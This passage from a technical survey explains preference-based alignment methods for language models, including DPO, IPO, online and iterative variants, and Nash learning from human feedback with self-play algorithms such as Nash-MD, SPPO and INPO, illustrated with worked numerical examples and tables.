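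L_DPO = −E log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) ), where r̂(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

This is the reward model's loss with the "implicit reward" r̂ in place of a network's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, because an r̂ of this form can then match any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. That constant changes neither the loss nor the optimal policy.

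In the ideal case, then, DPO and reward-based RLHF have the same optimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this holds even if people's preferences violate Bradley–Terry, in which case both methods make the same mistake, provided that some finite set of rewards fits the preferences best. This result assumes that both methods reach their exact optimum, which finite data and real networks don't guarantee.

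### What an update does to one pair

Training moves the policy's weights in the direction

β E[ σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ]

The bracket on the right makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The σ term in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and β is 0.1. The table shows the loss and weight for four possible states of the policy.

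| State of the policy | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | r̂, preferred | r̂, rejected | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Wrong order | −43 | −33 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Right order | −36 | −44 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Right order, both less probable | −42 | −54 | −0.2 | −1.6 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

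When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without the weight, only raising the probability of preferred summaries and lowering that of rejected ones, it degenerated into repeating words such as "when".

The last state has the lowest loss, although the preferred response is about seven times less probable than at the start. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. The lost probability must go to other responses, which the dataset may not cover. Lambert shows a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the gap widened while the log-probability of the preferred responses gradually fell.

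### What DPO saves

DPO uses two networks during training, the policy and the reference model, while standard PPO uses four. The reference model and the dataset do not change, so a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and store them instead of keeping the model in memory. Lambert says this cuts peak memory by about half. DPO also avoids generating text during training, which is the slow part of PPO.

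DPO also has less to tune. Rafailov and colleagues used one learning rate and batches of 64 pairs throughout, with β = 0.1 except for summarisation, where they set it to 0.5. They also argue that DPO avoids a source of instability because it doesn't need a critic to estimate expected reward. This is a good argument about the optimiser, but it doesn't show that a fixed set of pairs contains enough information to train a good policy.

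### The original results and their PPO baselines

The most controlled of the original tests used GPT-2-large to continue film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure exactly how much reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO was trained directly on the classifier's scores. Reward-model error can't explain that second result, so PPO must have fallen short of the optimum of its own objective.

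On TL;DR, DPO and PPO started from the same public supervised model, a version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and learned from the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared their summaries with the human-written ones. At sampling temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less.

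People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO won 54% of the time when GPT-4 was told to favour concision and 47% when it wasn't. Rafailov and colleagues used the prompt with the concision instruction for their main results because it produced judgements that agreed better with people's overall. DPO also did better on news articles, where its summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time, although PPO had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts.

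The PPO summariser came from TRLX, an open-source library. The paper's appendix gives PPO settings for the sentiment task but not for summarisation, so it is hard to judge how well tuned this baseline was. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter PPO policy had beaten the human summaries about 70% of the time. People judged those summaries, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 57% from GPT-4's judgements, but the two systems clearly shouldn't count as the same baseline.

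The dialogue experiments had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on HH-RLHF, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute, and DPO matched or beat it. Overall, the paper's experiments made a strong case that DPO could match the open PPO implementations of 2023 with less compute. They didn't show that DPO beat PPO at its best, and later experiments with more careful PPO training often found that PPO did better.

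### IPO and the problem of certain preferences

DPO's loss falls as the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses widens, so when all the labels for a pair agree, no finite gap minimises the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the optimum then gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

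Small samples often produce such certainty by chance. If 80% of people prefer a response, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. Reward-based RLHF has the same weakness in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that, in practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its score gaps finite and the KL penalty effective. DPO lacks this protection because it has no reward model, though stopping training early can replace some of it.

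They trace the problem to how both methods value a win rate. Under Bradley–Terry, both in effect maximise the log odds of winning, log(q / (1 − q)), less the KL penalty. Log odds have no upper limit, and they value an increase from 99% to 99.9% slightly more than one from 50% to 90%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead maximises the win rate q itself, against responses from a fixed policy. Because q can't exceed 1, a large enough β always holds the policy near the reference model. The resulting loss is

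L_IPO = E[ ( log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )² ]

With β = 0.1, IPO's target for the gap between the log ratios is 5. In the "right order" state above, the gap is already 4 + 6 = 10. DPO would still widen the gap, while IPO would shrink it towards 5.

Suppose the reference model produces two responses, A and B, equally often, and everyone prefers A. DPO moves A's probability to 100% for any β. IPO's optimum gives A a probability of 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, so β again controls how far the policy moves.

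Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in simulations with three or four possible actions. They trained no language models, so their results establish a flaw in DPO's loss but not how much harm it does at scale. IPO's fix also has a drawback. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target for every pair, which strengthens the training signal for near ties and weakens it for clear wins.

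*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises the more basic objection that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities, not the policy's overall distance from the reference model. If both log-probabilities fell by 20, the loss wouldn't change. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum, but only if the data cover every response the policy could give, which no text dataset comes close to doing.

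Many other variants change the loss. As Raheja and Pochhi describe them, KTO learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels instead of pairs, SimPO drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over a response's length, and ORPO merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning.

### Iterative and online DPO

As training changes the policy, the responses in a fixed dataset also become less like the policy's own output, so the labels provide less information about the mistakes it currently makes. In the TL;DR experiment, the response pairs came from a different model even at the start of training.

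Iterative DPO collects new preference pairs as training proceeds. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, were among the first to extend DPO this way. In each round, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a labeller picks winners and losers, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs before the next round. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, an 8-billion-parameter model generates 16 responses per prompt.

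*RLHF Workflow* (2024) adds each round's pairs to those from all earlier rounds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a self-rewarding version in which the policy scores its own responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a pair.

Online DPO shortens the round to a single training step. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample two responses from the current policy, use another language model to choose the better one, and update the policy immediately. Across several tasks, human raters preferred this method to both offline direct methods and RLHF. The online policies received new labels throughout training, so some of their advantage over offline methods may come from the additional feedback rather than from training on the current policy's responses.

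*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that iterative DPO consistently beats the offline version, but requires a lot of repeated generation and labelling. DPO was meant to avoid most of this work, and labelling with a reward model also requires the network that DPO removed. Iterative DPO still has a simple loss and needs no critic. A claim that "DPO" beats or loses to PPO is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the experiment used.

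### DPO in recent open models

Lambert, who helped develop the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, lists several recent training recipes that include DPO. SmolLM3 (July 2025) and Olmo 3 (November 2025) were trained with DPO on reasoning traces, the written working before an answer, after supervised fine-tuning. Liquid AI trained LFM2 (November 2025) with a length-normalised version of DPO on partly fresh data, then used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. For Nemotron 3 (December 2025), NVIDIA combined DPO with a related classification loss in one offline stage.

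Some of these recipes still involve a reward model. Nemotron 3's developers, for example, used one to score the training data. The recipes also differ on where preference pairs should come from. Tülu 3 found that including some of the model's own responses helped. Olmo 3 drew on later research suggesting that the quality gap within a pair matters more than the source of the responses, so a 32-billion-parameter model can supply the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model the rejected one.

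Lambert thinks the choice of direct method matters far less than the base model and the data. He suggests that DPO may have a low profile at leading labs because it reliably produces a good model but not the best one, and most labs have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. He thinks DPO is most clearly useful in recipes like Olmo's, which combine training data from many teacher models.

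## The case for a policy that no rival beats

Reward-based RLHF and DPO both assume that each response has a single score. No set of scores can reproduce a preference cycle, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. IPO drops the scores and maximises a win rate, but only against responses from one fixed policy. Munos et al. and Swamy et al. look for a policy that wins at least half the time against any policy.

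### One cycle, two policies

Munos and colleagues point out that a group can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses y₃, y₂, y₁ from best to worst, another third rank them y₂, y₁, y₃, and the rest rank them y₁, y₃, y₂. Two thirds then prefer y₂ to y₁, two thirds prefer y₃ to y₂, and two thirds prefer y₁ to y₃. How often real preferences form such cycles is a long-standing research question.

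Suppose a developer collects 1,000 labels on each pair. In the first two pairs, the favoured response wins about two thirds of the labels, but y₁ beats y₃ in 68%, a deviation that sampling error could easily produce. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels gives scores of about 0.018 to y₁, 0 to y₂ and −0.018 to y₃.

| Comparison | Share of labels | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| y₂ beats y₁ | 66.7% | 49.6% |
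| y₃ beats y₂ | 66.7% | 49.6% |
| y₁ beats y₃ | 68.0% | 50.9% |

Each response wins one of its match-ups and loses the other by a similar amount, so the model gives all three almost equal scores, which don't capture the cycle. With a negligible KL penalty, the best policy under these scores outputs only y₁, but a rival that always answers y₂ beats it two times in three. If y₁ had beaten y₃ in 65% of the labels instead, y₃ would have had the top score, and the policy would have output only y₃.

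The Nash policy gives y₁ a probability of 0.325, y₂ 0.351 and y₃ 0.325. Against this mixture, each response wins half the time. For y₁, the win rate is 0.325 × 0.5 + 0.351 × 0.333 + 0.325 × 0.68 ≈ 0.5. Every rival policy is a mixture of the same three responses, so none can win more than half the time. If y₁ beat y₃ 65% of the time instead of 68%, the probabilities would be 0.345, 0.310 and 0.345, so a small change in the labels produces only a small change in the policy.

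Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single response does. Swamy and colleagues add that the mixture can't please everyone but doesn't leave a large group consistently unhappy. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) object in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that randomness can be undesirable in applications that need consistent answers. They propose a sequential game in which one policy answers and a second sees that answer before trying to improve on it. Without a KL penalty, the first policy gains nothing by randomising in this game.

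The Nash policy's advantage is also limited to the worst case. Against an opponent that picks one of the three responses at random, always answering y₁ wins 50.4% of the time and the Nash policy wins 50%. The Nash policy helps against a rival that exploits the weakness of y₁, but a deployed chatbot may never face one. The better argument for the Nash policy is probably fairness. If the policy always answers y₁, the same two thirds of people always get a response they like less than y₂, whereas under the Nash policy, which mixes responses, the disappointed group changes.

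A realistic KL penalty weakens the example further. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for summarisation, the reward-based policy gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22. Its strongest rival, which always answers y₂, beats it only 54% of the time. With InstructGPT's β = 0.02, the policy gives y₁ a probability of 0.63 and the rival wins 59% of the time. When scores are this close, the policy puts nearly all its probability on one response only if the penalty is much weaker.

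Still, for some preferences no finite β makes the two policies match. Swamy and colleagues prove this for both reward-based RLHF and DPO with an example in which a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The Nash policy gives a and b a probability of 5/12 each and c 1/6. Their proof for the reward-based case assumes that a and c have equal scores, but a Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of each pair would score c above a. The conclusion still holds because b scores above a either way, so with a uniform reference model the reward-based policy always makes b more probable than a.

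### The preference game

In the general version, which Munos and colleagues call Nash learning from human feedback, two players each submit a policy. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and the first player's payoff is its win rate:

P(π ≻ π′) = E P(y ≻ y′ | x)

The average runs over prompts x, responses y from π and responses y′ from π′. The second player receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′), so the payoffs always sum to one. The Nash policy is

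π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

The policy that no rival beats is the one that does best against its own strongest rival. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. It wins at least half the time against every rival, and no policy can guarantee more, because a rival can always copy it and win half the time. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) calls this policy the "von Neumann winner", while Swamy and colleagues prefer "minimax winner", an older term from voting theory.

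If one response beats all the others, the Nash policy always gives that response. When Bradley–Terry holds, this response also has the highest score, so maximizing reward leads to the same policy. The two objectives can still differ if something restricts the policy. In an example from Munos and colleagues, Bradley–Terry holds and y₁, y₂ and y₃ score 0, 2.20 and 0.69, but the policy must give y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. Mixing y₁ and y₂ in that ratio gives an average score of 0.73, higher than the 0.69 from always giving y₃, but y₃ beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. The example proves that average score and win rate are different goals, but the margin is tiny and the restriction artificial, so it doesn't show that the difference is often large. A KL penalty can act as a softer version of this restriction.

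The game can include a KL penalty of its own:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

The game subtracts a penalty from each player's payoff for its distance from the reference model and adds that penalty to the other player's payoff. Munos and colleagues prove that this version of the game has exactly one Nash policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies it with the quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players favour better actions without always choosing the best one.

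Like β, τ sets the strength of the KL penalty, but here, as in IPO, the penalty is weighed against a win rate instead of a score. In the earlier example with responses A and B, where 73% of people prefer B, reward-based training with β = 0.1 raised B's probability from 20% to 99.98%. With τ = 0.1, the Nash policy gives B only 72% of the time, and a rival that always answers B beats it 57% of the time. So with a KL penalty, the claim that no rival beats the Nash policy holds only when the penalties are counted along with the win rate.

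### Why one player is enough

Swamy and colleagues prove that a developer can find a policy that no rival beats by training one language model against itself. Training two models against each other would take more memory and tends to be unstable. One model is enough because the game is antisymmetric, meaning that if the players swap policies, they also swap payoffs. Suppose two copies of the same learning algorithm start from the same policy. Each faces the same opponent and gets the same feedback, so both make the same update and remain identical in every round. The developer can therefore drop one copy and let the other play against itself.

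The theorem applies to any no-regret algorithm. An algorithm's regret after T rounds, Reg(T), is the total payoff the best fixed policy would have earned against the same opponents, minus the total payoff the algorithm earned. An algorithm is no-regret if Reg(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. Gradient descent is no-regret in the theorem's idealised setting.

The payoffs explain why this leads to the Nash policy. Swamy and colleagues score a certain loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a certain win as 1. A policy averages 0 against itself, so the algorithm's total payoff is 0. If some rival beat the average of all T policies by 0.1, it would have earned 0.1 × T against the opponents the algorithm faced. The regret would then be at least 0.1 × T, or 0.1 per round. But regret per round shrinks towards zero, so after enough rounds no such rival can exist.

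In general, no rival beats the average policy by more than Reg(T)/T. The theorem states that the average policy is a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate minimax winner, where the factor of 2 comes from adding both players' errors. For common algorithms, this error falls in proportion to 1/√T. If one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, so preferences without cycles need not slow the method down.

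The reward in round t is a response's win rate against the current policy:

r_t(y) = E P(y ≻ y′), with y′ drawn from π_t

A response's win rate against the current policy changes whenever the policy does, unlike a fixed reward model's score. The policy above gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities of 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22. Against this policy, y₁ wins 49% of the time, y₂ 54% and y₃ 47%, so training shifts probability towards y₂. As y₂ becomes more common, y₃ wins more often and gains probability, and then y₁ does the same. The current policy can keep circling the Nash policy without settling on it, which is why the theorem covers only the average.

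An average of policies is awkward to deploy because a developer would have to store every earlier version of the language model and pick one at random for each request. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats last-iterate convergence as a requirement for language models.

The win-rate reward is also similar to a reward model's score. Munos and colleagues prove that if people compare pairs of responses from a policy π, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to enough of those comparisons correctly predicts each response's average win rate against π, even if it is wrong about individual pairs. Its scores therefore rank the responses in the same order as r_t. Swamy and colleagues likewise suggest that reward-based RLHF or DPO may find the Nash policy on average if developers keep collecting comparisons from the current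 policy and refit often enough. The case for the game is thus much stronger against a reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes than against one that developers keep retraining.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD, an algorithm whose final policy approaches the Nash policy of the game with a KL penalty. "MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods used here to improve a policy in steps while penalising KL divergence from a starting point.

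Each round begins by constructing an opponent, a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference model:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − η_t τ) · π_ref(y)^(η_t τ)

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are proportional to the expression on the right and sum to one, and η_t is the step size. The policy then moves towards responses that beat this opponent, without going too far from it:

π_{t+1} = argmax_π [ η_t P(π ≻ m_t) − KL(π ‖ m_t) ]

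This has an exact solution:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp( η_t P(y ≻ m_t) )

Each response starts with its probability under the mixture, and the update shifts probability toward responses with higher win rates against the mixture. The table shows one step in the cycle example, with a uniform reference model, τ = 0.05 and η_t = 4, which give the reference model a weight of 0.2 in the mixture.

| Response | Current policy | Opponent | Win rate against opponent | New policy |
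|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| y₂ | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| y₃ | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The Nash policy of this penalised game assigns the three responses probabilities of about 0.33, 0.35 and 0.32, so the step corrects much of the excess on y₁ but slightly overshoots on y₂.

Writing π*_τ for the Nash policy, Munos and colleagues prove that every step satisfies

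KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η_t τ) KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η_t²

The factor 1 − η_t τ shrinks the remaining distance, while 2η_t² allows for the error that a step can add. If the step size stays fixed at η, the bound never drops below 2η/τ. The steps therefore have to get smaller, and with η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)) the result after T rounds is

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

Under this schedule, the reference model's weight in the mixture is 2/(t + 2). The opponent is the reference model itself at t = 0, but the weight falls to 0.2 at t = 8 and 0.02 at t = 98, so the policy ends up playing almost entirely against itself. Unlike fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies, this method doesn't require storing earlier policies.

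Standard online mirror descent uses the same KL term but measures win rates against the current policy instead of the mixture. One algorithm based on it also has last-iterate convergence. Unlike the Nash-MD bound, however, its guaranteed speed depends on the smallest probability that the reference model gives any response it can produce, which is minuscule for a language model.

The bound is weak when the penalty τ is small, though. It guarantees a KL divergence below 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds at τ = 0.1 and 8 million at τ = 0.01. The proof also assumes that win rates are known exactly and that the policy is a table with a separate probability for each response, instead of a neural network.

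Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study policies controlled by shared parameters and trained on sampled comparisons. They prove last-iterate convergence for simple self-play if the KL penalty is strong enough, and remove that condition by adding a second penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the policy. Their proofs still need conditions that keep training from stalling at a poor policy, and they verify these conditions for certain families of policies. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also proves last-iterate convergence, with a faster guaranteed rate when preferences are close to differences between scores, which is also when a reward model would be nearly right.

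Chen and colleagues remove the KL penalty, which also removes the bias towards the reference model. After an initial period, the distance between their algorithm's policy and a Nash policy of the original game shrinks by a constant factor each round. They credit Nash-MD with the same kind of rate in the penalised game, but the theorem that Munos and colleagues state gives only 1/T. The guarantee requires a Nash policy that gives every possible response some probability. The cycle example has one, but real text almost certainly doesn't, because gibberish loses to any sensible answer and a Nash policy would therefore give it zero probability.

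### Dependence on who wrote the responses

The cycle example also illustrates Munos and colleagues' point that a reward model's scores depend on which responses people compared. Suppose the comparisons come from a policy that writes y₁ half the time and y₂ and y₃ a quarter of the time each. Then y₂ is compared with y₁ more often than with y₃, and since it usually beats y₁, it gets the top score. With the same human preferences, y₃ gets the top score if the policy writes y₂ half the time, and y₁ gets it if the policy writes y₃ half the time.

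Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the best Bradley–Terry fit gets some pair wrong, its score gaps depend on how often the policy writes each response. A preference model learns a separate target for each pair, the proportion of people who prefer y to y′, which doesn't depend on how often the pair appears. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that developers could keep a preference model between training rounds and simply add data, but would have to relearn a reward model.

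This independence holds in an ideal case, where the network can represent the true probabilities exactly and the data are unlimited and include the pairs in question. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data or an imperfect network, a preference model can also depend on where its data came from.

Missing pairs are a problem for both kinds of model. Pásztor and colleagues note that if a dataset leaves out one of the three pairs in a cycle, the reward model ranks the responses in a strict order, and the top response depends on which pair is missing. Without the comparisons between y₁ and y₃, the scores in the example become about −0.69 for y₁, 0 for y₂ and 0.69 for y₃. These gaps are so large that the policy collapses even without a weak penalty. With β = 0.05 and a uniform reference model, it answers y₃ almost every time, although y₁ would beat y₃ 68% of the time.

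Pásztor and colleagues describe the Nash policy as independent of the dataset, but this is true only if the preference model has the right probability for the missing pair. A preference model trained on the same two pairs has to predict that probability without data on it. If it predicts that y₃ beats y₁, its Nash policy will also always answer y₃. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that new data must cover both informative responses and the opponents that expose badly learned parts of the game. Covering enough opponents takes many comparisons because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses.

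## How self-play preference methods train a language model

Self-play can use PPO, but most language-model versions train more like DPO, by fitting the policy's log-probabilities to labelled samples. A typical run has about three rounds. In each round, the current policy generates several responses to every prompt, a judge compares them, and the policy trains on the results.

### From a win rate to a training target

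Many of these methods start from the same multiplicative update:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η r_t(y)) / Z_t

Here r_t(y) is the win rate of response y against the current policy π_t, η is the step size, and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) = η r_t(y) − log Z_t

The right-hand side is the target change in the log-probability of y. As with DPO, nobody can compute the normaliser for real text, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid computing it.

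Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replace log Z_t with the constant η/2. Their method, SPPO, then fits each response's target by regression:

L_SPPO = E[ ( log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − η( r̂_t(y) − 1/2 ) )² ]

The average runs over responses sampled from π_t, and r̂_t is an estimated win rate. Suppose the policy writes five responses to a prompt, and the preference model gives one of them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of beating the other four. If its comparison with itself counts as 0.5, its estimated win rate is 3.5/5 = 0.7. With η = 1, the target is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so training should make the response about 22% more probable. A response with a win rate of 0.3 has a target of −0.2, and the probability of one that wins half the time should not change.

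DPO's loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely. SPPO avoids this weakness because it gives each response its own target. SPPO also resembles a policy gradient method that uses the win rate as the reward and 1/2 as the expected reward, with no critic or clipping.

The constant η/2 equals log Z_t if all responses have the same win rate, but then there is nothing to learn. Wu and colleagues show that log Z_t approaches log((e^η − 1)/η) if the responses have a strict order, so that the better one always wins. This value is about 0.54 at η = 1, close to η/2. But their experiments used η = 1,000, where it is about 993 and η/2 is 500. They argue that the constant doesn't have to be exact because it only needs to reduce noise, like the baseline in a policy gradient.

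With an η of 1,000, the response with a win rate of 0.7 has a target of 200, but a response with a log-probability of −40 can't gain more than 40. Training can't reach such targets, so in practice they set the direction and relative strength of the push on each response, while the learning rate and the length of training determine how far the policy moves. SPPO's theorem that the average policy approaches the Nash policy requires a small η. At 1,000, the highest win rate that the inequality in its proof can guarantee the average policy against its strongest rival is no more than 0.05%.

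### Losses that compare two responses

Subtracting one response's target from another's cancels log Z_t, as in the derivation of DPO. Direct Nash optimisation (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this and then uses a cross-entropy loss. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, set out the loss, which in the notation used here is

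L_DNO = −E[ p log σ(Δ) + (1 − p) log σ(−Δ) ]

Δ = (1/η) [ log( π(y₁) / π_t(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂) / π_t(y₂) ) ]

p = σ( r_t(y₁) − r_t(y₂) )

The loss is lowest when Δ equals the difference between the two win rates. For win rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the difference is 0.4 and p is about 0.60, so the policy learns a mild preference for the better response.

Both losses need an estimated win rate for each response. If each comparison returns only a win or a loss, estimating the win rate to within 0.1 of its true value takes more than 100 comparisons per response, according to Zhang, Yu and colleagues in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*.

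An earlier paper from the same group avoids estimating win rates altogether. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, introduce INPO, which works on the game with a KL penalty of strength τ. Its update includes the reference model:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp( η r_t(y) )

This is the Nash-MD update, except that the win rate is against the current policy instead of the mixture. INPO's loss needs only one winner and one loser:

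L_INPO = E[ ( h(y_w, y_l) − η/2 )² ]

h(y, y′) = log( π(y) / π(y′) ) − (1 − ητ) log( π_t(y) / π_t(y′) ) − ητ log( π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) )

The fixed target η/2 works because both responses come from the current policy. Suppose a response wins 60% of its comparisons against other responses from that policy. Its target is η/2 in the 60% of pairs it wins and −η/2 in the 40% it loses, which averages to 0.1η. SPPO would give it the same target, η(0.6 − 0.5), but would have to estimate the 60% win rate first. Zhang and colleagues prove that their loss has the same minimum as one that uses the true win rates.

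### Online IPO as self-play

Setting ητ = 1 in INPO's loss removes π_t from h and makes the target 1/(2τ). INPO then has the same loss as IPO, with τ in place of β, but computes it on fresh pairs from the current policy, as Online IPO does.

The original IPO aims to beat one fixed policy. In online IPO, the opponent is the current policy, so the method becomes self-play. Tiapkin and colleagues show that its update is the same, up to scaling and clipping, as a policy gradient step that compares two sampled responses. For each pair, the step widens the log-ratio gap between winner and loser in proportion to

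1/2 − τ × (current gap)

With τ = 0.1, the push is 0.5 when the gap is zero and falls to zero when the gap reaches 5, the IPO target in the earlier example. If the same two responses are sampled again and the judge prefers the other one, the push reverses direction. Over many samples, the pushes cancel at the Nash policy of the game with the KL penalty. A method that looks like a variant of DPO can therefore also be a simple form of reinforcement learning.

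### Why the policy can circle

As the cycle example showed, plain self-play can circle the Nash policy without settling on it. The reason is clear from how the distance changes after one multiplicative update:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η P(π* ≻ π_t)

In the three-response cycle, the Nash policy π* wins exactly half the time against any policy, so the last term is η/2. The current policy also wins half the time against itself, so log Z_t is at least η/2, because the exponential function curves upwards. The distance therefore can't shrink, and it grows whenever the responses have different win rates.

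Measuring win rates against a trial policy can fix this. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, then returns to the original policy and uses those win rates for the real step. The table compares this with a plain step in the cycle example, using η = 4 and no KL penalty.

| | Current policy | After a plain step | After a look-ahead step | Nash policy |
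|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of y₁ | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.325 |
| Probability of y₂ | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.351 |
| Probability of y₃ | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.325 |
| KL distance from the Nash policy | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.040 | 0 |

The plain step lowers the probability of y₃, even though y₃ is more likely under the Nash policy than under the current one. The look-ahead step lowers it less, because y₃ does better against the trial policy, which produces y₂ more often.

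If one response beats all the others, plain self-play with small enough steps moves towards it. Circling is a problem only when the best responses beat one another in a cycle, so the importance of the remedies depends on how much such cycles matter.

### Remedies and the games they solve

A fixed KL penalty, as in INPO, also stops the circling because it keeps pulling the policy towards the reference policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calls the reference policy a magnet. With a fixed magnet, the final policy approaches the Nash policy of the regularised game, which includes the KL penalty. A stronger pull makes the policy converge faster but leaves it further from the Nash policy of the original game.

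Their method, MPO, therefore trains for a set number of steps, replaces the magnet with the current policy and repeats. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea and solves each regularised game with INPO or another algorithm.

The earlier example with two responses, where 73% of people prefer B, shows why this works. With τ = 0.1, the first regularised game raises B's probability from 20% to 72%. Using each new policy as the reference for the next game raises it to 96%, then 99.6%. The sequence approaches the original game's Nash policy, which always gives B. But the starting model has less influence each time, so the developer loses some of the protection the KL penalty was meant to provide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this worry but report that training stayed stable in their experiments.

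In tests on a synthetic game with three responses, plain mirror descent, SPPO and iterative DPO all failed to converge. INPO converged to the Nash policy of the regularised game, and only COMAL converged to the Nash policy of the original game.

Optimistic updates instead use the previous round's win rates to forecast the next round's. In ONPO, the later method by Zhang and colleagues, each round first updates an auxiliary policy with the win rates just observed, then takes another step on the assumption that they will change little. This needs no KL penalty in the game and only one set of comparisons per round, but the policy has to train twice. The NeurIPS version of the ONPO paper proves a guarantee for the final policy in games with a single Nash policy, although Zhou and colleagues list the method as having none.

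Nash Prox, from Tiapkin and colleagues, keeps the reference model fixed and adds a second anchor, a slowly updated average of the policy's recent weights. The second anchor stabilizes training without changing the game the method solves.

| Method | What it changes | Game it solves | Policy the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, DNO in theory | Nothing beyond the plain update | Original | Average |
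| Online IPO | Fixed reference model | Regularised | Final, if the penalty is strong enough |
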